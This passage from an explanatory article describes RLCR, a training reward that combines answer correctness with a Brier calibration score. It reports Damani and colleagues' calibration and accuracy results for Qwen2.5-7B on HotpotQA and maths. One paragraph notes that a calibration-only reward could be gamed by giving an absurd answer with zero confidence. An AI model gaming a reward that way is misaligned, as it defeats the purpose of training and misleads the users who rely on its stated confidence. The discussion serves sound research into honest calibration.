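so the best confidence to state is q = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the numbers are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average |
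|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

Overconfidence and underconfidence both lower the average reward. When the model's stated confidence equals p, the probability that its answer is correct, the average reward is p². This grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stated with 70% confidence, would average −0.21, while a deliberately absurd answer stated with zero confidence would score 0. A logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but it has no lower limit, so the absurd answer can still score higher even when correctness earns 1 point. For example, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, stated with 40% confidence, would average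 −0.27. If correctness had more weight, the problem would remain for answers less likely to be correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that low confidence would often be appropriate. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets, including maths, science and trivia.

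| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Answer key | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Answer key, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, a model rewarded only for matching the answer key had a calibration error of 0.37, exactly the error of a model that is correct 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

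Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. With the same instructions, the model trained with the answer key only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even when it was told to skip that reasoning.

Training on maths gave similar results, with a small loss of accuracy on other tasks. On maths problems, RLCR was almost as accurate as a model rewarded only for correct answers (72.7% against 72.9%), and its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On other kinds of questions, its accuracy was 50.9% against 52.5%, and its calibration error was 0.25 against 0.49. A version first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty had a lower calibration error on these questions, 0.18, but its accuracy fell to 43.8%.

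The proof shows which confidence earns the most reward on the training questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to state that confidence or stay calibrated on other questions. An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar question sets is still large, about the gap between stating 80% confidence and being right 59% of the time. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.
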